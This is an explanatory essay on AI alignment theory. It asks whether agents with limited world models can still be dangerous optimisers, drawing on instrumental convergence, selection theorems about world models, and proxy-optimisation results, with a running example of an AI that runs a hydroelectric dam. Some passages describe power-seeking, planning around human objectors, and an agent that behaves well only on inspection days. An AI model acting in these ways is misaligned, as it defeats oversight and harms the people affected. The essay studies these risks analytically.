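# Can agents with limited and differing models of the world still be dangerous optimisers?

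## What is the argument that optimising agents come to dominate, and where does prediction enter it?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. According to a well-known argument, capable agents tend to gather resources and influence whatever their goals are, and people will fare badly if the agents' goals are unlike their own. The argument depends on prediction, because an agent that gathers resources now to achieve something later needs some way to tell how those resources will help. Real agents predict imperfectly. They leave most of the world out of their calculations and rarely look far ahead, and two agents with the same facts may make different forecasts. How much these shortcomings weaken the argument depends on which of its steps need prediction and how good the prediction has to be.

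### Choosing by predicted consequences

A consequentialist agent picks actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it prefers. It may have any preferences at all, and the term here does not refer to the moral theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of people who go to the airport in order to be in Oxford later. A chess program that searches through moves and replies is also a consequentialist, but only about the chessboard. Humans follow consequences from one domain into the next. For example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and the prize money rents a car for a trip to buy milk.

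The usual formal version gives the agent a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome o, and a world model M, which assigns each outcome a probability given each action a. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

a* = argmax over a of Σ P_M(o | a) · u(o), summing over outcomes o.

The agent chooses using P_M, but the outcome depends on the true probabilities, P(o | a), which do not appear in the formula. Tarsney (2025) considers agents of exactly this kind in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) requires only that a system behave enough like a planner with a model and objectives for an observer to predict its behaviour by treating it as one.

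A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions. It can be written out or, as is common, implicit in the agent's behaviour. A program that learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, may contain no forecast of what happens when the paddle moves. It repeats what won before. Arbital's term for such systems is "pseudoconsequentialist", and natural selection is the largest example. These systems seem to predict outcomes as long as their surroundings stay the same. Natural selection shaped human bodies around reproduction, but it did not promptly adjust them when people began using birth control.

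Suppose an agent operates a hydroelectric dam and sets how much water goes through the turbines each hour. Its world model has two variables, the level of the reservoir and the price of electricity, and its utility function is revenue. It has no variable for the river downstream, so harm to the fish, irrigation canals and village that depend on the river doesn't affect how the agent scores a release.

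Optimisation means steering the world into a small set of states that rank high by some measure. Very few of the ways a year of releases could go earn close to the maximum revenue, and a good dam agent achieves one of those few. Researchers sometimes measure optimisation in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of possible outcomes. The result of strong optimisation can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. For example, a chess spectator too weak to guess the computer Deep Blue's next move could still guess, with some confidence, who would win.

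### From useful means to dominance

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Water behind the dam is a small example. The agent does better with a fuller reservoir whether its goal is revenue, a steady supply for a factory or a reserve against drought, because stored water gives it more options. Bostrom (2012) gave the general claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates include survival, keeping one's final goals intact and acquiring resources. Tarsney observes that many if not all of the proposed candidates fall under the heading of power.

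The thesis describes a default, which can have exceptions. An agent whose goal is flood control, for example, does better with a low reservoir, because the empty space catches the flood. The thesis also doesn't assume that agents have a separate drive for power. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, illustrates this with plane tickets, which passengers buy because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. The entry adds that a means has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Not everyone accepts that agents will pursue something because it is useful to their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that the leading arguments fail to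 show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Alex Turner argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that convergence depends on how an AI generates and selects its plans.

An agent, or a kind of agent, dominates when it has lasting control over most resources or over which outcomes occur. The extreme case is Bostrom's "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can set global policy alone. The argument that optimising agents come to dominate has five steps.

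1. Consequentialist agents choose actions by their predicted consequences. *(Uses prediction.)*
2. Some consequences increase an agent's later ability to steer. *(Does not use prediction.)*
3. Agents that reach such consequences steer more from then on. *(Uses prediction, where agents reach them on purpose.)*
4. Over time, these agents outcompete the others. *(Uses prediction, measured against that of rivals.)*
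5. If their goals differ from ours, we lose. *(Does not use prediction, unless the agents must get round people who resist.)*

Step 1 is close to a definition, but whether people will build such agents is an open question. A May 2026 post, *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, argues from reinforcement learning that they will, and predicts early signs in current language models, such as a model that starts a task by logging in to the server it will need. The post also predicts that what models learn by simulating human text will work against this tendency. Some designers would prefer to leave consequentialism out, but according to Arbital, linking actions to results is most of what makes a capable AI useful, so a design without it may be of little use.

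Some consequences bring power whether or not anyone has noticed. A full reservoir gives its operator more options even if the operator never looks at the gauge. Agents can gain power through luck or through reinforcement of whatever happened to work, but to pursue it deliberately an agent needs a model that includes power. According to the LessWrong entry, a program has no reason to treat extra computing power as useful unless it grasps that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more. Bostrom ties the chance of recognising such reasons to intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes, among the prerequisites for an attempted takeover, enough knowledge of the world to recognise the paths to it. The dam agent can work out the value of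 stored water but not the value of buying a second dam, because its model contains no dams for sale.

Having power does not finish the matter either. An agent with a great deal of money and a bad forecast buys the wrong things.

The argument depends most on its claim about competition, a version of which the LessWrong writer plex named the Convergent Consequentialist Cognition Thesis in 2026. The thesis says, roughly, that patterns which steer the world towards states where they can steer more will tend to dominate over time, because they outcompete patterns that are worse at optimising over long horizons. Other values lose influence wherever they compete with this one. plex named the thesis in a comment prompted by an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on which Fortune (2026) reported in January. Amodei complained that pessimists about AI mistake a vague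 argument about incentives for a proof. plex accepted the criticism and asked mathematically minded readers to help state the thesis precisely. plex calls the current statement "pre-formal" and says that nobody has proved the strong version, though plex thinks Turner's theorems on power-seeking come closest but don't quite show what the thesis needs. plex still believes the thesis but doesn't expect a universal proof, because some civilisations may manage to coordinate.

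The argument is that an agent has limited foresight and a limited number of bits with which to narrow the future, so any bits it uses for something else are not used to gain power. Under competition, the agents that remain are those that value power for its own sake, and plex expects the same sorting among the parts of a single mind and among organisations. This claim is much stronger than the five steps, in which power remains a means. It requires competition so tight that diverting a little effort is fatal, and plenty of competition is looser. For example, a firm can give two per cent of its profits to charity for a century and survive. One reply to the comment limits the thesis to settings where feedback on actions is late or uncertain. *Conversation with plex* (2025) records an earlier discussion of the thesis's many-agent side between plex and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

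Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* contains an earlier form of the same step. Christiano writes that patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats or companies obsessed with growth, can come to dominate a complex system unless competition or successful suppression prevents it. He treats competition as a check on this process, whereas plex treats it as the cause. The two views are compatible, because rivalry among influence-seekers may keep any one of them from taking everything while influence-seekers as a group still dominate.

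Christiano also argues that anyone trying to root out influence-seeking needs an epistemic advantage over the influence-seekers, and that the effort fails once the influence-seekers can outthink them. This step therefore depends on how well each side predicts relative to the other. An agent with a poor model may prevail over agents with poorer models, or lose to one with a slightly better model.

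The last step concerns goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an agent that predicts well need not be benevolent. Tarsney, who defends only part of the argument and is unsure how much weight the whole deserves, points out that getting from power-seeking to catastrophe requires further premises. One is that developers cannot predict an agent's behaviour well enough before deployment to be very confident that they have trained an unwanted tendency out of it.

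### How a model can fall short

No agent inside the world has a complete model of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, explains that the model has to fit within the environment it models, so it cannot represent every detail of it. Every real agent therefore leaves something out or gets something wrong, and the dam shows several ways this can happen.

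The dam agent has a partial model, one that covers only some of the variables in the environment. A model can also cover the right variables too coarsely. If the agent recorded the reservoir only as high, middling or low, it could treat two levels a metre apart as the same, even if one was just below the top of the dam. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it predicts, or cares about, the results of its actions. It may predict further ahead than it cares about. For example, it might forecast the spring snowmelt six months ahead but give no value to anything after this week.

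False structure is harder to repair, because a misspecified model cannot represent how the environment really works, whatever data it receives. Suppose the agent assumes that its actions don't affect the price of electricity, when the dam is large enough that its releases push the price down. Years of price records will sharpen the agent's estimates without correcting the mistake, because no setting of the model's parameters allows releases to move prices. A partial model can be perfectly accurate about the variables it covers, provided the missing ones do not affect them. If the village won a court order limiting releases, the river would begin to affect the reservoir, and the agent's forecasts of the reservoir's level would also start to go wrong.

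All of these are facts about one agent's model, whereas divergence is a relation between agents. Their models diverge when they cover different variables or give different predictions. For example, a second agent might run the irrigation canals using a model that includes river flow and soil moisture but not the price of electricity. Its model is as partial as the dam agent's, and the two diverge. Two identical dam agents on similar rivers have equally partial models that don't diverge, so whatever one overlooks, the other overlooks too. Agents whose models cover the same variables can also diverge, if one expects the price of electricity to rise in August and the other expects it to fall.

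### Damage with and without dominance

An agent could dominate without doing harm if its goals were good, and Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. The dam agent, which controls only the water in one valley, can do harm without dominating. If the price peaks for two hours every evening, the agent earns more by holding the water back all day and releasing it in a rush, which leaves the riverbed nearly dry at five o'clock and flooded by six. This is side-effect harm, meaning damage to something the agent does not aim at and may not represent.

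Strategic harm is damage that an agent does by planning around people who would object, so it requires some model of those people. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the damage from a nuclear meltdown, which spreads and is hard to clean up without any planning behind it, from the damage done by an agent that works to keep its power. He considers power-seeking the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe, because systems that do not seek power can do harm only with the power they already have, and will not fight to keep it when people intervene.

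That is persuasive about a single dam with an attentive regulator, but less so where the harm is slow and spread across a whole society. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes institutions that pursue what they can measure, such as police forces that reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, until the figures people use to notice trouble become unreliable. No agent in that half needs to seize anything, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

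To plan around objectors, a system needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a model broad enough to answer questions such as what would happen if the system tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, plans superbly but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. The dam agent has none either, and it cannot hide its evening floods from a river inspector because its model doesn't include one. Suppose its designers, hoping to make it more careful, add two variables, one for the fines an inspector can impose and one for the days on which the inspector visits. The agent's goal is still revenue, and the most profitable schedule may now be to run the river gently on those days and flood it on all the others.

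## How much of the world must an agent model in order to steer it?

The dam agent earns its revenue with a world model of two variables. An agent that controlled more than a valley would presumably need a larger model, and people who worry about capable agents often assume that capability and knowledge grow together. Whether they must is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have been trying to prove an answer since cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals.

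In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. The proof establishes much less than the title, which implies that controlling a system well requires understanding it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, the uncertainty about what state the environment will be in) must have a deterministic policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation and never picks at random.

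Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, since it assigns an action to each state. But a policy can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a reservoir's level stays steady whenever its gate is half open. A bolt that holds the gate in that position regulates the reservoir as well as anything could, and by the theorem's standard the bolt is a model of the reservoir.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

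A more convincing theorem needs tasks that a bolt would fail. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Its transition function gives the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to a given next state. The agent sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

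The simplest goal in this setting is to bring about one of a chosen set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent chooses each action based on its goal and what has happened so far.

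Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible, measured here by a failure rate δ. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time. This definition requires only competence and assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or whether its preferences are coherent.

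Theorem 1 states that for any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from having the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose the dam's gate jams one time in five when the agent opens it with the reservoir full, and the agent can always clear the jam and refill the reservoir. The agent must press one of two buttons, then open the gate 25 times with the reservoir full. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the gate jams at most k times, or if it pressed the right button and the gate jams more than k times. Nothing it does after pressing the button affects how often the gate jams, so the only skill is in choosing the more likely outcome.

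With k set at 4, the chance of at most 4 jams is 0.42, and a perfect agent presses the right-hand button. With k at 5, the chance of at most 5 jams is 0.62, and it presses the left. The agent switches at the median number of jams, which is 5 out of 25, so the questioner can work out from the agent's choices alone that the gate jams one time in five. A less than perfect agent can switch in the wrong place, but with a failure rate of 0.5 it can switch only at 4, 5 or 6. Anywhere else, it would lose more than half its chance of success. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

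These goals seem designed to test knowledge of probabilities. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call this class of goals unnatural and note that success at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues can partly answer this objection. Their proof requires competence at only n such goals for each transition, and they expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work. The maintenance robot's choice is also an ordinary one, and any agent that usually chooses well between two long courses of action must be responding somehow to the odds of each.

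The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans, or that an engineer would find one by looking inside the agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the same warning about a related 2024 theorem on causal models. The distinction matters little for the argument about dominance, which allows a world model to be implicit in behaviour. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, may well be right that an agent can do without explicit representations, but if it is competent at enough long tasks, its behaviour must still contain the information in a world model.

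### Rare events and short horizons

The error bound gives some idea of what a competent agent does not need to know. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), it works out as follows.

| True probability of the transition | Error bound at depth 51 | At depth 201 | At depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

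A goal of depth 51 has two sub-goals for each of the gate's 25 openings and one for the button. At that depth, a transition with a probability of 0.5 can be estimated to within 0.1. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an estimate of zero is within the bound.

If the gate jams one time in a hundred, for example, the chance of no jams in 25 openings is 0.78, so a perfect agent presses the left-hand button even when k is 0. An agent that believes the gate can never jam does the same, and the test cannot distinguish the two agents when the jam probability is below about 0.027. The bound guarantees an estimate of a 0.01 probability to within a tenth of its value only if the agent is competent at goals of depth about 19,800. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 is enough. A dam's rare transitions include the failure of the wall,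 so an agent can be competent without learning the probability that people downstream may most want it to know.

The depth of the goals an agent can pursue matters more than how often it fails at them. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501, the model extracted from its behaviour is still off by at most 0.1 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. An agent can therefore fail at most very long tasks and still contain an accurate model. Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained with between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error at depth 50 nevertheless fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. However, these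 agents planned with explicit learned models. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but provides little evidence about whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

A purely myopic agent, at the other extreme, pursues only goals that its next action will achieve or fail to achieve. Theorem 2 shows that even if such an agent is optimal at every one-step goal, its choices place no limit on any transition probability. If the dam agent is asked to get the reservoir into a given band within the hour, it needs to know which gate setting gives the best chance, but not whether that chance is 30 or 95 per cent. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal and reveals nothing about those effects. Myopia, which some researchers favour as a safety design, therefore removes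 the need for a recoverable model, though the agent may still have to know which action is best for every immediate target.

### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Real agents often randomise, and they seldom see the whole state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both kinds of agent, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Randomising also makes the estimate less precise. For an even chance and 25 attempts, the error bound for a perfect agent rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives, such as a set number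 of jams or of clean openings in a row.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, as Cifuentes acknowledges. It applies even to a world in which every state looks the same to the agent, although such an agent has no obvious way to have learned anything. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. An agent can achieve one of these goals without ever finding out, and after its first choice the policy in the proof moves at random. The theorem assumes that the agent bets correctly about things it cannot see, and it follows that the agent knows about them. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent could be ignorant of the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

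*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states more convincingly, by testing the agent on its own observations. Its results are selection theorems, which deduce what an agent must contain from how well it performs. Each test specifies a series of actions and some event in the observations that follow, and the agent bets for or against the event. If the event has a probability of 0.75 and the agent bets against it three times in ten, it wins 60 per cent of the time. The best bettor wins 75 per cent, so the agent falls short by a fifth, a regret of 0.2. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet on the less likely side, except where the event is close to a coin toss and either bet wins about as often.

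Simple bets show only whether an agent puts a probability above or below one half. An agent that thinks rain has a 60 per cent chance bets the same way as one that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeats the choice with different chances. With ten evenly spaced chances and an agent that has no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. Another theorem concerns memory. The dam's gauge may show the same level after a week of rain as after a week of drought, although the level is about to rise in one case and fall in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two weeks will bet the same way after both, so it must be wrong after one of them.

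Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over the tests, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a limit on regret for every goal. The average is easier to check in a real system, but it gives less assurance, because an agent with low average regret may still be badly wrong about a few transitions, and practice at longer goals may not correct these errors.

The tests also determine what the agent has to know. If no test depends on the difference between two situations, the agent can have low regret without telling them apart. In a valley where it rains every day, an agent can do perfectly well by always betting on rain, as in the bolt example. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have nearly no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memories make the same distinctions, perhaps under different labels. Agents with divergent models must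 therefore differ in the tests they have to do well on, in how well they do on them, or in what they know beyond what the tests require.

All of these results concern new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. For example, a reservoir's level and its gauge reading rise and fall together, and an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes which. But if somebody breaks the gauge, the agent needs to know that this doesn't change the water level.

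### Leaving variables out at no cost

Another line of work in reinforcement learning starts from the opposite concern, that agents waste effort modelling things they don't need. Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, give the example of a squirrel that has to run along a row of 16 cells to reach a nut, while a hawk patrols another row at five times the squirrel's speed. The squirrel can shelter in bushes on the way. The environment also includes a cloud, winds and changing weather, but the squirrel needs only three variables to plan the best possible run: its own position, the hawk's position and the hawk's direction of flight.

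Alver and Precup prove that an agent which plans perfectly with a partial model of this kind achieves exactly the same value as it would with a complete one. This follows almost directly from their definition, since they count a variable as irrelevant only if omitting it does not harm the plan. Their more substantial results concern computation and learning. The squirrel's three variables have 512 combinations. Adding the weather, as either fine or wet, would double that number and roughly quadruple the computation in each round of a standard planning method. With a fixed amount of experience to learn from, an agent is also likely to plan better with the smaller model, because there is less in it to get wrong.

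Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already given a general account of when one model will do in place of another. Planning methods commonly work by repeating a small calculation. For a policy π and a function v that scores each state by the reward to expect from there on, the calculation is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

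which is the immediate reward plus the score of the next state, discounted by γ. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of scoring functions, if they give the same answers to this calculation throughout. A planner that uses only those policies and functions cannot tell the models apart, however much they disagree about other things. Grimm and colleagues argue that this explains the success of several programs, including the game-playing system MuZero, which learn models for planning without trying to reproduce their surroundings in full.

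How much of the world an agent must model depends on the range of goals it has to be able to achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent must have an accurate model of everything in its environment, while Alver and Precup's squirrel performs perfectly without knowing about the weather. These results are compatible because the squirrel has only one goal. If it also had to reach the nut while the cloud was overhead, before the rain came, or after the wind had changed, each new goal would make another variable relevant. A squirrel that could achieve any goal anyone might state about its world would have to model all of that world.

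Grimm and colleagues prove a version of this. As the set of policies and functions grows, the set of adequate models shrinks until only the true one is left. In an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying the transition probabilities takes 1,900 independent numbers. If the planner has to evaluate five independent policies on ten independent scoring functions, adequate models can vary along at most 1,000 dimensions. With twenty functions, only the true model is adequate.

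*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) studies the intermediate case of agents that are competent only with a limited set of actions, those that reliably do what the agent intends. For example, a robot arm beside a block can pick it up, but the same movement misses from across the room. The paper proves, as one would expect, that an agent competent at long tasks made up of such actions has an accurate model of what those actions do. The proof does not cover the agent's model of other actions.

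Considering fewer actions greatly shortens the search. If a task needs one particular series of four actions, trying series at random from 100 possible actions takes 100 million attempts on average, whereas with five candidate actions it takes 625. In a simulated task with three blocks, a search that used a language model to predict the results of any action found no reward within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the list of actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average. If the list omits a necessary action, however, the planner will never finish the task. Khetarpal and colleagues guard against this by giving the omitted actions a small chance of being tried.

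### The narrow but strong optimiser

An agent can therefore steer one thing optimally and know almost nothing else. To measure how little it needs to know, Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If the observer initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely, and the environment has N states and m actions, the observer learns exactly N log m bits. If the dam agent distinguishes 20 reservoir levels and 12 price bands, it has 240 states, and with four gate settings its optimal policy conveys 480 bits, or 60 bytes. Fully specifying the transition probabilities among those states would take 229,440 numbers.

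For a real dam, the figure is only illustrative, because real valleys are not random environments. The theorem also covers only optimal policies that are deterministic and memoryless. Within those limits, it holds for any reward that differs between states and for both long and short horizons. This is consistent with Theorem 2, under which a myopic agent's choices place no limit on any probability. The 480 bits are about which action is better in each state, and an observer can learn much about that without being able to estimate the probability of any single transition.

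An AI system that understands only a small part of the world can still optimise perfectly within that part, so the common reassurance that such a system cannot optimise very hard is wrong. The dam agent, for example, can drain the river without knowing anything about it. However, great skill in one domain is no evidence that a system knows about people, so it is no evidence that the system is capable of strategic harm.

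An agent with a narrow goal may still need a broad model. A variable is relevant if it affects the reward by any route, and a longer horizon opens more routes. An agent that maximises tomorrow's revenue can ignore the village downstream, but one that maximises revenue over ten years has to allow for the court order that the village might win. Its best plan then depends on villagers, lawyers and judges, even though its goal is only to make money. Similarly, the squirrel has no interest in hawks, but it has to model the hawk that can stop it from reaching the nut.

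For agents with broad goals, the theorems also undercut the objection that real agents predict too badly to control much. An agent that is reliably competent at a wide range of long tasks cannot be a poor predictor of the transitions those tasks depend on. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to learn while acting, and only as fast as the world responds. Anyone who argues that poor prediction will hold AI back should therefore expect it to hold back general competence too, and would have to revise the argument if AI became generally competent.

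These theorems set only a minimum, and an agent may know far more than its goal requires. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that language models are trained on text full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model may learn about all of these while learning to predict the next word. Sixty bytes are enough to run the dam at its most profitable for a week, but a language model given the same job would already have been trained on text about river inspectors.

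## What happens to the things an agent leaves out of account?

An agent may harm something it leaves out of its model without losing anything itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this problem in a November 2014 discussion on Edge.org, where Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued that fear of machines taking over is a religious story told in technical terms. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford presented Russell's comment as a description of its own position.

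A variable that nobody mentioned can end up at an extreme rather than at an arbitrary value. Yudkowsky explains why in *Edge instantiation* (2016), using an early proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. If the agent counts smiling faces, the plan that produces the most of them makes each one microscopic. The agent has no preference about the size of a face, but material saved on one face can go into another.

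### Sharing the water

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy towards its maximum.

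Theorem 1 states that if the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Lowering the omitted attribute would not affect the proxy, but raising the included one would increase it, so the robot had not yet reached its best state.

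Suppose the dam's turbines stand at the end of a tunnel that empties into the next valley, so that water sent through them never reaches the river. The agent has 100 units a week to divide between the turbines (a) and the river (b). People value both, and the true value of a week is ln a + ln b, where the logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. An even split gives the highest value, 7.82. The agent's revenue depends only on a, so if the least it can let into the river is a leak of 0.01 units, it sends the other 99.99 through the turbines, and the true value is about 0. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, but since ln a + ln b is the logarithm of a times b, the fall from 7.82 means that the product of the two flows has dropped from 2,500 to about 1.

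At first the agent seems to be succeeding. If the turbines start with 10 units of water and the river with 90, the true value is 6.80. It rises to 7.82 as the agent moves water to the turbines, then falls back to 6.80 by the time they have 90. Most of the damage comes at the end. As the turbines go from 99 to 99.99 units, they gain 1 per cent more water and the true value falls from 4.60 to 0. By then a little more water would be worth about 10,000 times as much in the river as in the turbines.

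### When people end up worse off

Driving an omitted attribute to its floor isn't always bad. If the true value were a + b/2, sending all the water through the turbines would be best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which people are sure to suffer. Roughly, the condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The dam meets the condition because its true value falls without limit as the leak shrinks.

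Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may not be low. Suppose the law requires a minimum flow in the river, and the agent cannot break the law. The results below start from 10 units for the turbines and 90 for the river.

| Minimum flow in the river | True value once revenue is at its maximum | Loss compared with the best split | Loss compared with the start |
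|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 7.82 | 6.80 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 3.23 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 6.80 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 7.38 | 0.45 | −0.58 (a gain) |

With a minimum of 20, people are better off under an agent that ignores the river than they were before the agent arrived. The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

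Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. If both hold, optimising the proxy must end in a worse state than the present one. The dam meets this condition in the first two rows of the table and fails it in the last two. Neth notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm will come, and that the model mostly ignores uncertainty.

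Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy the system optimises. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. A site that began with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, could pass through the best arrangement and still end up worse than it started.

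### When leaving something out does no harm

The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. Leaving a variable out does no harm if the agent's actions don't affect it. If separate springs fed the turbines and the river, with no channel between them, the agent could maximise its revenue without affecting the river. The agent's actions can even improve something it leaves out. If silt wears out the turbines, an agent that traps it upstream may clear the water for the fish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint excludes such cases, because in their model more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others.

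An agent can also affect things that don't affect how well it performs. Alver and Precup's squirrel did no worse for ignoring the weather, but their theorem makes no guarantee about what happens to the weather. The squirrel's run happened not to affect it, whereas the dam agent's choices do affect the river.

Russell wrote "often", which allows that some omissions are harmless, though these probably become rarer as an agent gains options. An agent that can only open and close gates has no effect on a forest in the next valley. If it can also borrow money and buy land, it may fell the forest to pay for another turbine.

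### Asking for an ordinary amount

The extremes so far come from maximising, so a natural remedy is to ask for an ordinary amount instead. Suppose the designers tell the dam agent to keep the turbine flow, v, at 50 units, and score it by −(v − 50)². Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, shows why a target of this kind can still be dangerous in an uncertain world. The expected score of a policy π is

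E[−(v − 50)² | π] = −var(v | π) − (E(v | π) − 50)².

The agent satisfies the second term by aiming at 50, and the first term rewards it for making the flow unusually steady. Suppose the dam has no room to store water, and wet weeks bring 140 units and dry weeks 60, equally often. If the agent splits the water equally between the turbines and the river, the turbines get 70 or 30 and the expected score is −400. If it always gives the turbines 50 first, the score is a perfect 0, but all the variation falls on the river, which the score leaves out and which gets 90 units in a wet week and 10 in a dry one.

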